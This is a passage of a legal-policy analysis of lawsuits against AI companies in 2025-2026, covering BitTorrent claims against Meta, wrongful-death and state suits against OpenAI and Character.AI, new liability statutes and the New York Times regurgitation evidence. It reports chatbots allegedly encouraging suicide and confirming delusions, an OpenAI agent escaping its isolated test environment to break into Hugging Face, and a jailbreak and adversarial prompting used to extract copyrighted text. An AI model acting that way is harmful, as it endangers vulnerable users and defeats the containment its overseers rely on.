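Lower damages would weaken the threat against everyone. Canada caps statutory damages for non-commercial infringement at $5,000. If the innocent account holder would pay at most $5,000 plus her own lawyer's bill if she lost, and always recovered her legal fees if she won, fighting would cost her $1,000 on average, so she would do better to refuse a $3,000 demand.

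Whether $3,000 is too much for someone who did download the film depends on how many downloaders are never caught. If monitoring catches one download in 150, the expected penalty from a $3,000 payment is $20, the price of the film. For a $150,000 award, the expected penalty would equal that price if monitoring caught one download in 7,500. Sag accepts that damages may have to exceed the price to deter people whom owners rarely catch. But Congress last raised the statutory damages range in 1999, before BitTorrent existed, and monitoring has since made violations much easier to find, so the range may now be too high.

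### The same monitoring tools turned on Meta

In July 2025 Strike 3 and another film company, Counterlife Media, sued Meta, accusing it of using BitTorrent to download their films to train AI models. In an earlier case brought by book authors, Meta had admitted downloading pirated books for AI training, the kind of copying that also led to Anthropic's settlement with authors. After learning of this in January 2025, the film companies searched an archive of infringements going back to 2018 and found that 47 of Meta's corporate IP addresses had downloaded their films 157 times.

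The companies then looked for other addresses that behaved similarly, for example by downloading files with the same keyword on the same day. They found seven ranges of addresses and a home connection. Judge Eumi Lee's *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the alleged total as 6,008 downloads of 2,396 films. Meta's corporate addresses account for less than 3% of those downloads, so the size of the claim depends mostly on whether the companies matched the other addresses correctly.

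Meta relied on *Cobbler Nevada*, arguing that any of its many employees, contractors or visitors could have downloaded the films. Lee rejected the argument in June 2026. On one day in December 2022, downloads through two of the address ranges included pornography, a *Teen Titans* film, *Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles* and an episode of *Teen Mom*. This mix suggested that a program was searching for a keyword, not that a person was choosing something to watch. Lee also ruled that the companies did not have to show that Meta had used their films in training, because downloading and sharing them would already infringe copyright, so the companies could win without anyone examining an AI model. Lee had to assume at this stage that their factual allegations were true, so the ruling does not establish that Meta downloaded anything.

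Van der Sar reports in *Adult Film Producer Unmasks Prolific 'John Doe' Torrent Pirate as Meta Executive* that the claim has since grown to 2,973 films and as much as $446 million, or $150,000 per film. Unlike most John Does, Meta can afford to contest the identification. It says most of the downloads came from addresses it doesn't control, and most of the corporate addresses belonged to an internet service it had acquired and then phased out in 2019. It has confirmed that a former data engineer was behind the home connection, which Strike 3 linked to 97 films.

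Discovery has given both sides material for their arguments. *Meta Employees ‘Interacted’ With Pirated Copies of Adult Films, Filing Shows* (Van der Sar) describes an October 2026 court filing in which Meta acknowledged that several employees appeared to have viewed or opened the films. Meta said it had found no evidence that they had downloaded the films through BitTorrent or that their activity was related to AI training.

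Strike 3 also wants to connect the case to one of its routine John Doe suits, against a man it identified as an executive in Meta's virtual-reality division. It says the downloads at his home began hours after it first sent its evidence to Meta's lawyers, which might mean that Meta had moved the activity there to hide it. But Strike 3's complaint alleges that Meta had used hidden addresses since 2018 and kept downloading on its corporate addresses long after Strike 3 sent the evidence. Meta says the man had left the company before the alleged downloads took place, while Strike 3 says it has traced some of them to several years before he left. Lee turned down the request to connect the cases until Strike 3 had permission to disclose the man's name, and Strike 3 had not renewed the request by early November 2026.

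## The lawsuits brought against AI companies so far

Strike 3 found its claim against Meta with software it already ran to catch people who share films. Suits over what chatbots tell people usually start after someone dies or becomes ill following long conversations with a chatbot. The family or the user reads back through those conversations and contacts a lawyer.

### The docket at the end of 2026

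The blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World listed six product liability suits in its *Tracker of Tort Lawsuits v. AI companies* (2025) on 2 November 2025. Five were against Character.AI, an app for chatting with invented characters, and Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology and hired its founders. The sixth was against OpenAI. Four days later, the Social Media Victims Law Center (2025) announced that it and the Tech Justice Law Project had filed seven more against OpenAI. By mid-October 2026, the blog's unofficial count in *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (2026) included about 80 injury and state suits against OpenAI, up from eight in early November 2025, plus 29 copyright suits. The count is rough, and its list of states suing OpenAI wrongly includes Pennsylvania, whose complaint is against Character.AI.

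| Who is suing | Defendants | Main claims | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Families and injured users | Character.AI, Google | Defective design, negligence | Several families settled in early 2026 on secret terms |
| Families, injured users and victims of users | OpenAI | Defective design, negligence, wrongful death | Pending, many before one court in San Francisco |
| People whom a chatbot falsely accused | Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Defamation | OpenAI won one case, Meta settled another |
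| Book authors and publishers | Anthropic | Copyright infringement | $1.5 billion settlement |
| At least eleven states | OpenAI | Deceptive safety claims, children's data, public nuisance | Pending |
| Oregon and Virginia | Elon Musk's companies | Misleading consumers about Grok's safeguards | Pending |

A few organisations file many of the injury suits, as in disability-access litigation. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Tech Justice Law, working with other firms, had brought a dozen complaints against OpenAI before it added four in October 2026. These complaints make up about a fifth of the blog's total.

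Documented outputs are best suited to defamation claims, yet the tracker listed only six defamation suits in November 2025. In one, the radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI after ChatGPT told a journalist that Walters had embezzled money. A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because the journalist had seen warnings about errors and had not believed the answer.

### The families' suits

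Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. He had spent months talking to one of the app's characters. Character.AI argued that the constitutional right to free speech protected the character's words. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal court in Orlando, allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed. She declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as speech, and she held that the app was a product for the purposes of Garcia's claims about its design rather than the ideas it expressed.

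One of the other family suits, from New York, alleged that the app had made a girl, called "Nina" in the court papers, dependent on it. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas. They did not disclose the terms, so nobody outside the cases can say what such a claim is worth. No appeals court reviewed Conway's ruling.

Matthew and Maria Raine brought the first wrongful death suit against OpenAI, in San Francisco in August 2025. Their son Adam, who was 16, had begun using ChatGPT for schoolwork and later confided in it about suicide. He died in April 2025, and his parents found the conversations on his phone. They allege that the chatbot discouraged him from confiding in his family and helped him plan his death. They also allege that OpenAI's moderation technology flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but that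 nothing stopped the conversations.

OpenAI answered in November 2025 that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had shown signs of suicide risk for years before he used the product. It also blamed his "misuse" of ChatGPT, citing terms that forbid minors to use the service without a parent's consent and forbid all users to bypass its safeguards. The plaintiffs cite the same conversations as evidence that the chatbot's warnings were not working.

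Another suit, filed on 14 October 2026, may be harder to answer in this way. Tech Justice Law (2026) describes Mathias Habib as a 15-year-old with no history of mental health problems, who died after ChatGPT led him into philosophical conversations about whether life was suffering. A police investigation found no family or emotional cause. If a jury accepts this account, OpenAI cannot point to an earlier illness, but it can still dispute that ChatGPT caused his death. The same organisation filed suits that day for Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, who say that months of conversation with ChatGPT made them psychotic, and who are both recovering.

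Most of these cases are going to the same court. In February, Judge Stephen Murphy signed the order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), which brought together the twelve suits mentioned earlier, filed in several California counties. In a coordinated proceeding, one judge decides questions the cases share, such as which internal records OpenAI must hand over, but each plaintiff still has to prove an injury separately. First County Bank filed one of the twelve for the estate of a woman whose son killed her after ChatGPT allegedly confirmed his delusions about her.

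Coordinating the cases spares the plaintiffs from duplicating discovery, but it also concentrates effort on one system. Tech Justice Law says the proceeding concerns the design and release of GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI launched in May 2024 and removed from ChatGPT in February 2026. A verdict could still establish rules for later models, but it would provide little direct evidence about their faults.

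Some newer suits involve other systems and other kinds of victim. Edelson PC (2026) filed the first wrongful death suit over Google's Gemini, on behalf of the father of Jonathan Gavalas. The complaint alleges that Gemini drew Gavalas into a delusion, led him to attempt a mass-casualty attack near Miami's airport, and contributed to his suicide. In another of the firm's suits, a woman says that ChatGPT helped her former partner produce fake psychological reports, which he used to harass her. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports a case similar to the earlier warfarin example, in which the parents of a woman with epilepsy are suing over a schedule ChatGPT designed for reducing her anti-seizure medicine.

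Google publicly responded to the Gavalas case by saying that its models "generally perform well" in such conversations, according to WNYC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses*. That could be true without answering the complaint, because a product that handles almost every crisis well can still have a defect that kills someone. But how often the models perform well in ordinary use does matter in judging how much safer a different design would have been, and only the companies have the conversations needed to measure it.

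### The states and their outside lawyers

Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026, in a case that the law firm O'Melveny (2026) described as a blueprint for other states. On 1 June, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, and it also named the chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant. Less than two weeks later, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Alexandru Stan, 2026) reported that 42 state attorneys general were investigating the company.

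Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed their own suits on 14 October. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public that ChatGPT was safe when it knew otherwise. Their examples range from encouragement of suicide and dangerous medical advice to bad tax advice. They also say OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent. Texas sued soon afterwards.

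OpenAI told the Associated Press that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them. The AP report, which Fortune published as *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), says that every incident in the eight suits may have happened before August 2026, when OpenAI introduced a version for teenagers. The states reply that it is far from clear whether the new version is less dangerous.

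The eight complaints share long identical passages because the states share counsel. The Iowa Attorney General's *Retention of Special Counsel* (2026), a letter from April, helps to explain how those lawyers are paid. It asks a state council for permission to hire the law firm Kibler Fowler & Cave on a contingency fee to investigate and possibly sue OpenAI. The letter does not give the percentage or the terms in the other seven states. It says that competitive bidding was not feasible and that the claims were new and had "not been litigated to judgment in any court".

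Florida also uses a private firm, Keller Postman, which announced its role in *Florida Files First-in-the-Nation Lawsuit Against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *States Turn to Outside Firms to Generate Big Privacy Settlements* reports that a firm that helped Texas reach a $1.38 billion privacy settlement with Google could earn up to $371 million, or 27% of the settlement. In August 2026, two months before the eight states sued, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement of claims over social media and children.

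A state suit brought by private lawyers on a contingency fee is partly private enforcement. The lawyers take the financial risk, so they will favour cases that promise a large recovery. But representing a state gives them powers that a private client could not. A state generally doesn't need an injured plaintiff, and it can often seek a penalty for each violation. Unlike in a qui tam suit, an elected official has to approve the case before it begins. This helps guard against weak claims, but less so if the official pays nothing when the case fails.

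California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the complaint accuses the company of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could endanger the public.

On 23 November Oregon and Virginia sued several of Elon Musk's companies over the chatbot Grok, as reported in OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk's AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026). Grok had offered image editing to all users since December 2025, and people soon used it to make sexual images of real women and, researchers warned, of children. Virginia alleges that the companies left out safeguards that most developers use, then misled consumers in January about whether they had fixed the problem. The state is seeking $2,500 for each wilful violation. If a court counted 100,000 images as separate violations, the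 penalty would be $250 million.

### Where the legal theories stand

California law gives a plaintiff two ways to prove that a design is defective. The plaintiff can show that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or that the design caused the injury, in which case the company must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. In a chatbot case, the second test might be applied to the chatbot's tendency to agree with users. OpenAI could argue that a warm, agreeable manner helps millions of people, and the plaintiff could reply that OpenAI could have kept the chatbot warm without having it agree with a user's delusions.

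Judge Conway's ruling supports treating a chatbot app as a product, but it decided only whether the Garcia lawsuit could continue. Judges elsewhere don't have to follow it.

Negligence depends partly on whether the company could have foreseen the harm, which is hard to prove when a user attacks someone else. A woman sued OpenAI in Florida over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged the gunman. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company argues it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone.

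That defence is weaker if the company had already noticed the user. In the stalking suit, Edelson PC alleges that OpenAI's safety system had earlier flagged the woman's former partner as a possible threat. In its suits over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, the firm also relies on the fact that OpenAI's monitoring had flagged the shooter's account. Monitoring conversations can let a company prevent some attacks, but it also creates a record that plaintiffs can use if the company fails to act.

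The states' main theory, deception, avoids much of this difficulty. Under a typical consumer protection statute, a state has to show that a company's statements were likely to mislead people, but not that the chatbot caused a particular death. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the eight states point to OpenAI's unfulfilled pledge to spend more of its computing power on safety research and to the age ratings it claimed for its app. The theory depends on what the company promised, though, so a developer that sold the same chatbot with no promises about safety might be harder to sue.

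A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that the whole public shares, such as safety or health. Courts have applied the concept to polluted rivers and, with mixed results, to opioid sales. They usually order the defendant to end the danger, and sometimes to pay for repairing the damage. Because the injury is to the public, California may not have to wait for a model to hurt someone before it sues. In principle, it could therefore sue over a fault like the chatbot's advice on sabotaging a water supply, for which no private plaintiff exists.

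Nuisance is also the least secure of the four theories. A California appeals court recently refused to revive school districts' negligence and nuisance claims against social media companies, according to Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*. The ruling does not settle the OpenAI case, because a state attorney general has a better claim than a school district to speak for the public, but it suggests that judges are reluctant to extend nuisance law to online products.

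Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects chatbot developers less than it protects social media companies. The law bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided, and online services have used it to defeat many suits over users' posts. A chatbot writes its own sentences, so its developer has difficulty arguing that somebody else provided them. The argument is stronger when the chatbot merely repeats a passage from a website.

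*The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Alina Maria Stan, 2026) reports that courts have rejected Section 230 defences for chatbots. Garcia's case did not test this defence, because Character.AI relied on free speech instead. The Supreme Court has not decided whether Section 230 covers AI output. Congress could still give developers a new immunity, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that there would be "no liability shield" for AI safety risks.

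### Rights to sue that lawmakers wrote for AI

Plaintiffs in these cases have had to adapt older law, but California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, gives them a private right of action written for companion chatbots, systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. An operator must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. It must also maintain and publish a procedure for dealing with suicidal users. If it knows that a user is a minor, it must, at least every three hours, remind the user to take a break and state that the chatbot is not human.

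Anyone who suffers an injury in fact from a violation can seek an injunction, legal fees, and either actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. If an operator left out the three-hour reminder for 50,000 minors who could each show an injury, the minimum damages would be $50 million. The damages and fees resemble those that attracted high-volume law firms to disability-access suits in California. A tester with a timer could check for the reminder in one afternoon, but a harmful shift in tone over three months of conversation would be much harder to document.

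The injury requirement should prevent lawsuits by people who open an account only to find violations, but it is open to dispute whether a teenager who missed a reminder was injured. It is also unclear how far the law covers general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, which people use for companionship as well as homework.

In the European Union, the new Product Liability Directive expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and makes manufacturers liable for defects even if they were careful. Victims can recover for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost data. Free and open-source software is exempt when its developer supplies it outside any commercial activity.

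The Directive also addresses the Catch-22 over company records that Cen and colleagues described. A claimant who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order disclosure, and if the company refuses to comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the injury, if the claimant shows that this is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

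These rules should help an injured person who has a few saved conversations and no access to the model. They don't help a tester, because the Directive compensates actual losses and sets no fixed sum per violation. Nor can a claim under the Directive rest on a breach of privacy or an act of discrimination alone.

### The $1.5 billion settlement with authors

The largest payment so far came from a copyright case. Andrea Bartz and two other writers sued Anthropic in 2024 for training its Claude models on their books. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that the training was fair use, a legal exception that allows some copying without permission. But he held that fair use did not cover downloading millions of pirated books and keeping them in a permanent library. The writers had not alleged that Claude gave users copies of their work, so the case did not concern the model's outputs.

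Alsup then let the writers represent other copyright owners in a class action. Anthropic agreed to settle for $1.5 billion, a little over $3,000 for each of the about 480,000 books covered. Statutory damages would have ranged from $360 million, at the minimum of $750 per work, to $72 billion, at the maximum of $150,000.

The fees requested show how attractive such a case can be to lawyers. In his *Judge's Memorandum Regarding Petitions for Fees and Costs, and Order* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, December 2025), written days before he left active service, Alsup objected to a request for $300 million. The two firms he had appointed wanted $225 million, about eight times their normal charges for past and future work on the case. Three firms he had not appointed, including Edelson PC, wanted the other $75 million. He opposed paying those three anything and left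 the decision to his successor. If the court granted the full request, the owners would get about $2,500 per book.

Alsup argued that in a case this size the recovery depends overwhelmingly on the number of class members and hardly at all on the lawyers' efforts. By the same reasoning, a firm looking for its next AI case would do better with a minor breach that affected half a million people than with a dangerous answer that injured three. Even half the requested $225 million in fees would be four times the firms' normal charges, whereas a lawyer who wins a disability-access case gets only the normal charge.

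### Who found the faults

Few of these suits began with anyone testing an AI system in the hope of suing over it.

| How the fault came to light | Examples | Was someone looking for faults? |
|---|---|---|
| Saved conversations | Raine, Garcia | No, relatives read them after a death |
| The company's monitoring | Stalking suit, Tumbler Ridge suits | Yes, automated safety systems |
| The company's announcement | State claims over OpenAI's rogue agent | Yes, OpenAI was testing the agent |
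| Whistleblowers | The eight states' suits | Not for a lawsuit |
| Journalists and researchers | Oregon and Virginia's suits over Grok | Yes, but not for a share of damages |
| A state investigator's account | Pennsylvania's suit against Character.AI | Yes |
| Discovery | Bartz | Yes, after the suit had begun |

No plaintiff discovered the most serious technical failure in the lawsuits so far. In July 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced that an OpenAI agent had broken into Hugging Face's systems. According to a letter from the Iowa Attorney General (2026), OpenAI was running the agent without its usual filters against hacking, in a test environment that was supposed to be isolated. The agent escaped through a software vulnerability and reached the internet. Fifteen attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records of the incident, according to MLex's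 *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026), and Iowa later sued over the testing in a separate count. Iowa had asked to hire its outside lawyers in April, before the break-in. They were already preparing a case about ChatGPT and could add the new incident to it.

Oregon and Virginia filed the Grok suits ten months after the images had caused an international scandal, and both complaints also draw heavily on news investigations. Virginia's complaint quotes instructions that Grok's developer had published, which told the chatbot to "assume good intent".

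In Bartz, the writers' first complaint concerned a collection of pirated books called Books3. Their lawyers learned through discovery, after they had sued, that Anthropic had also downloaded millions of books from two other pirate libraries. The settlement paid for books from those two libraries.

Pennsylvania's suit against Character.AI, filed in May 2026, comes closest to using litigation as red teaming. A state investigator opened an account and talked to a character that claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist. The investigator was a public employee who would not receive a share of any money the state recovered. The closest private equivalent is the New York Times' copyright suit against OpenAI, for which the newspaper prompted the models to reproduce its articles.

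None of the injury suits described above appears to have started with a law firm's own tests. One would expect this if firms can't sue without a victim and already get more cases than they can handle from news reports and grieving families. Other groups still test AI systems deliberately. In October 2026 the watchdog group Common Sense Media reported that some protections in OpenAI's version of ChatGPT for teenagers did not work as intended. The group asked OpenAI to restrict the chatbot to adults until it could offer teenagers a safe product.

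## Evidence that plaintiffs produce by prompting

Before The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, it prompted OpenAI's models to reproduce its articles. Its case is the best test so far of evidence that a private plaintiff gets by prompting an AI system. Other news publishers and a group of book authors have brought similar claims in the same New York court, and the two sides have argued for almost three years about what the outputs prove.

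### Exhibit J and the charge of hacking

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next word. In a brief in the authors' case, OpenAI (2026) explains that if a passage appears many times in the training data, a model may learn it as a fixed sequence, like a proverb. Given the opening words, the model may then continue with the original text. Researchers call learning such a sequence memorisation and reproducing it regurgitation.

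Exhibit J of the Times's complaint contained 100 examples of regurgitation. In each, GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, received the opening of a Times article and continued with long stretches of the original. The complaint also includes requests that an ordinary reader might make. In one example from The New York Times' *Third Amended Complaint* (2026), a user complained about being "paywalled out" of "Snow Fall", a 2012 article about an avalanche, and ChatGPT responded with several paragraphs of it.

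In February 2024 OpenAI accused The New York Times of paying someone to "hack" its products. It argued that the results had taken tens of thousands of attempts, and that the prompts exploited a bug and broke its terms of use. On its web page about the case, *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, OpenAI still accuses the paper of manipulating prompts to "manufacture forced regurgitation".

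The Times replied that it had simply used OpenAI's products to look for evidence of copying, prompting them with the opening words or sentences of its own articles. It argued that if a model can complete an article from its first sentence, the developer must have copied the article, no matter how many attempts it took.

Both accounts can be true, because the paper's consultant could have worked hard to get the outputs without faking them.

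According to a July motion by the News Plaintiffs (2026), OpenAI searched the logs of its API, the interface that software developers use to send prompts, for the Exhibit J outputs soon after the Times sued. An AI company may have a record of every prompt that failed, whereas a shop owner has no record of the other shops where a disability-access tester found nothing wrong.

*OpenAI Seeks NYT’s Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reports that in March 2026 OpenAI asked Judge Ona Wang, who handles discovery in the case, to make the Times hand over the prompts and outputs used to create Exhibit J. OpenAI also wanted to question the consultant under oath. The publishers allege that OpenAI has destroyed virtually all of its API logs. If so, the Times's files may be the only full record of the failed attempts.

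### Counting regurgitation in real conversations

The publishers asked for 120 million logged ChatGPT conversations to find out what ordinary users receive. They agreed to start with the 20 million that OpenAI offered, but OpenAI then proposed to search those itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers. In November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million, with identifying details removed. According to OpenAI, she relied partly on Anthropic's willingness to produce five million conversations in another case. Judge Sidney Stein, who presides over the litigation, upheld her orders in January 2026, as reported in ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

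In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million. According to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026), these dated from before the company began using a filter to block regurgitation.

OpenAI's expert searched the 20 million conversations for the publishers' articles and found 24 cases of verbatim regurgitation, or 1.2 per million conversations, according to OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). With so few cases, sampling error alone means the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.8 to 1.8 per million. By OpenAI's account, the publishers' experts reported rates between 0.02 and 1.1 per million.

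At the logs' rate of 1.2 cases per million conversations, someone who read 50,000 conversations chosen at random would have about a 6% chance of finding even one case. Finding 100, the number in Exhibit J, would require reading about 83 million. If the consultant made 50,000 attempts, one in 500 succeeded, which is almost 1,700 times the rate in the logs. Exhibit J is therefore the product of targeted prompting, and nobody can use it to estimate how often readers get Times articles from ChatGPT.

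The rate of regurgitation in the logs can also mislead, because most people who use ChatGPT never ask for a news article. A more useful figure is how often the model reproduces an article in response to requests that could elicit one. Similarly, an airbag that fails in one crash out of ten fails on very few car journeys, so its failure rate per crash is a better measure of its safety.

Nobody has published that figure, but an estimate from the publishers' side gives a rough idea of how much it could differ. In a letter to the court arguing that almost all of the logs were irrelevant, OpenAI (2025) pointed out that the publishers and their expert had expected relevant outputs in only 0.001% to 0.006% of conversations. In a sample of 20 million, that would be 200 to 1,200 conversations, and the 24 cases would be 2% to 12% of them. These percentages aren't the failure rate per request either,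 because "relevant" may cover much more than requests for an article, but they are thousands of times higher than 1.2 per million.

A small rate can also produce a large total. At 100 million conversations a day, the volume assumed in the warfarin example, 1.2 per million comes to 120 cases a day, or about 44,000 a year. Most of the copied passages would be short. In the searches by the publishers' experts, the longest passages that OpenAI's brief mentions are 29 and 43 words, and copying a sentence or two does a newspaper little harm.

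The filter was designed to stop regurgitated text before users saw it, so it could have lowered the count. If it had stopped a great deal, the rate of regurgitation should be higher in the 88 million earlier conversations, but it does not seem to be. PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* (2026) reports that experts on both sides identified 68 alleged cases in 108 million conversations, a total that matches the two sets combined. That is about 0.6 per million, half the rate in the 20 million alone.

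The authors' case shows the same pattern. OpenAI's expert found passages from the authors' books 14 times in the 20 million conversations, or 0.7 per million. The authors found such passages 31 times in 108 million, or 0.3 per million. These comparisons make the filter a less likely explanation for the low rate, but they do not rule it out. Different experts counted the passages, OpenAI had called the older conversations unrepresentative, and it was already training its models to refuse requests for copyrighted text.

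The publishers also dispute the sample itself. They allege that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations and replaced about a tenth of the sample, leaving too few conversations in which ChatGPT had fetched live web pages. Their motion to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample at all was still pending in September 2026.

### What targeted prompting found

Experts on both sides have also tried to force the models to regurgitate. The table gives the results as OpenAI's briefs describe them.

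| Who ran the test | What they did | What they got |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's expert | Prompts about 710 randomly chosen articles, giving over 68,000 outputs | No regurgitation |
| OpenAI's expert | Over 9,400 adversarial prompts aimed at 19 randomly chosen articles | 2.3% of the articles' text on average |
| Publishers' experts | Over 250 million prompts, some to models that the public cannot use | Some text from under 2.6% of the works, and on average under 4.4% of each of those |
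| Authors' expert | Over 5.3 million prompts, mostly passages from the books with an instruction to continue | At most 1,899 consecutive words, or 0.62% of *A Game of Thrones* |

Finding no cases is weaker evidence than it looks. If a model regurgitated 44 times per million outputs, 68,000 independent outputs would still contain no cases about 5% of the time, so the test cannot rule out a rate more than 30 times the one in the logs. Prompts "about" an article also may not ask for its text.

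The choice of articles affects the results as much as the prompts do. Models tend to memorise passages that many websites have copied. The Times's complaint cites a restaurant critic's savage 2012 review of Guy Fieri's restaurant in Times Square, which readers shared widely. A random sample of the publishers' archives will mostly contain pieces that few people ever quoted, such as a list of sports results from 1941 that is among the works in the case. OpenAI's expert can therefore find almost no memorised text in a random sample, even though the Times can get the models to reproduce whole paragraphs of its best-known work.

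A 2.6% share could also be a large number of works. The Times alone says that OpenAI infringed 6,030,928 articles. If the share for the Times were close to 2.6%, its experts would have extracted text from about 157,000 of them. But the test used 250 million prompts, some of them to models the public can't access, which is very different from how a newspaper reader would use a model. It measures how much text the models could be made to produce.

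### The attempts that nobody sees

A plaintiff chooses which outputs to show the court. An exhibit with 100 successes looks the same whether the tester made 100 attempts (a 100% success rate) or 50,000 (0.2%). Without the number of failures, a reader can conclude only that the rate is above zero.

Repeating a prompt many times can make a rare output look routine. Suppose a prompt has a one-in-1,000 chance of producing a passage. A tester who sends it 1,000 times has a 63% chance of getting the passage at least once, and one who sends it 5,000 times has a 99.3% chance. Software can send 5,000 prompts cheaply. The tester can also try many wordings and articles, then report only the combinations that worked.

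In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a court in California had to decide how much of their prompting plaintiffs must reveal. The novelist Paul Tremblay and other authors had attached ChatGPT's summaries of their books to their complaint. OpenAI asked for all the prompts and outputs from the plaintiffs' lawyers' tests, including tests that had not produced the results the lawyers wanted. A magistrate judge granted the request in June 2024. Two months later, Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín overturned most of that order.

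She reasoned that the lawyers' choice of prompts reflected their thinking about the case. The prompts were therefore opinion work product, material that lawyers prepare for litigation and that the other side can almost never obtain. The authors had given up this protection by using some outputs in the complaint, but only for the prompts and account settings behind those outputs.

The ruling protects a real interest, because a list of failed prompts would show an opponent which theories the lawyers had tried and dropped. It also lets OpenAI partly check the evidence by sending a successful prompt another 1,000 times and measuring how often it works, if the same version of the model still exists. But OpenAI cannot learn how many other prompts the lawyers tried first. A tester who tried 500 different prompts and reported only the one that succeeded would seem to have found a serious weakness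 if that prompt worked every time.

OpenAI's request for the Exhibit J prompts raises the same issue in New York, where judges do not have to follow *Tremblay*. The consultant may have further protection because federal rules generally shield the work of an expert whom a party hires for a lawsuit but does not plan to call as a witness. It is doubtful that this protection should cover a complaint's main exhibit, since the Times chose to build its public case on the consultant's results.

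### Measuring memorisation without counting attempts

If a model's weights are public, anyone can calculate the success rate directly. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one). Multiplying the probabilities for the successive tokens in a passage from a book gives the chance that the model will reproduce the passage exactly.

Suppose a passage has 50 tokens and the model gives each correct token a 90% chance. The probability that it reproduces the whole passage is then 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so a tester would need about 200 attempts on average. For a 50% chance of reproducing it, the average probability per token must be about 98.6%. This calculation already accounts for failed attempts, so a tester has none to leave out.

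Cooper and colleagues used this method in *Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models*. They gave each model a short passage from a book and calculated how likely the model was to continue with the next 50 tokens of the original. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had at least a 50% chance of doing so for passages covering about 42% of the first Harry Potter book. The models had memorised very little of most of the books tested. A finding about one famous book can't establish what a model memorised from thousands of others, which is a problem for authors who want to sue as a class.

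OpenAI doesn't publish the weights of the models at issue, so outside experts have to send prompts and measure how much of a work the models reproduce. The results vary widely among companies. In *Extracting Books from Production Language Models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tried to extract the first Harry Potter book from four commercial systems. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced about 96% of it nearly word for word, but only after a jailbreak. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro produced about 77% without one. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 needed many more attempts and stopped after about 4%.

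The last result supports OpenAI's view that its safeguards work better than Exhibit J might suggest. It also shows why targeted prompting helps people find faults, because a sample of ordinary conversations would probably not reveal that a rival's model could reproduce almost a whole novel.

### When a requested output breaks the law

An output that a plaintiff gets by prompting can be a violation in itself or only evidence of one, depending on what the law forbids. The Black tester in *Havens* could sue because lying to her about whether apartments were available itself broke the Fair Housing Act. Copyright plaintiffs have a harder case, because copying is lawful if the owner permits it, and a defendant can argue that owners who hire someone to obtain a copy have given permission.

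A federal appeals court rejected that argument in *Olan Mills v. Linn Photo* (1994). A portrait studio had sent an investigator to a photo lab with copyrighted portraits, and the lab copied them. The court held that the copies were infringing because the studio had hired the investigator to help stop the lab's copying, not to authorise it. In *Capitol v. Thomas*, the file-sharing case with the $1.92 million verdict, the trial judge followed this reasoning and held that sending songs to the record companies' investigator could count as distribution. Some other courts have held that supplying a work to the copyright owner's agent does not infringe copyright.

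With a chatbot, a court must also decide who makes the copy. In 2008 the federal appeals court that covers New York held that viewers of the cable company Cablevision, not the company, made the copies when they recorded programmes on its remote equipment. A developer could similarly argue that the Times's consultant copied the Times's own articles. But a cable viewer gets exactly the programme they picked, while someone who types the first sentence of an article supplies only that sentence, and a model that the developer trained produces the rest.

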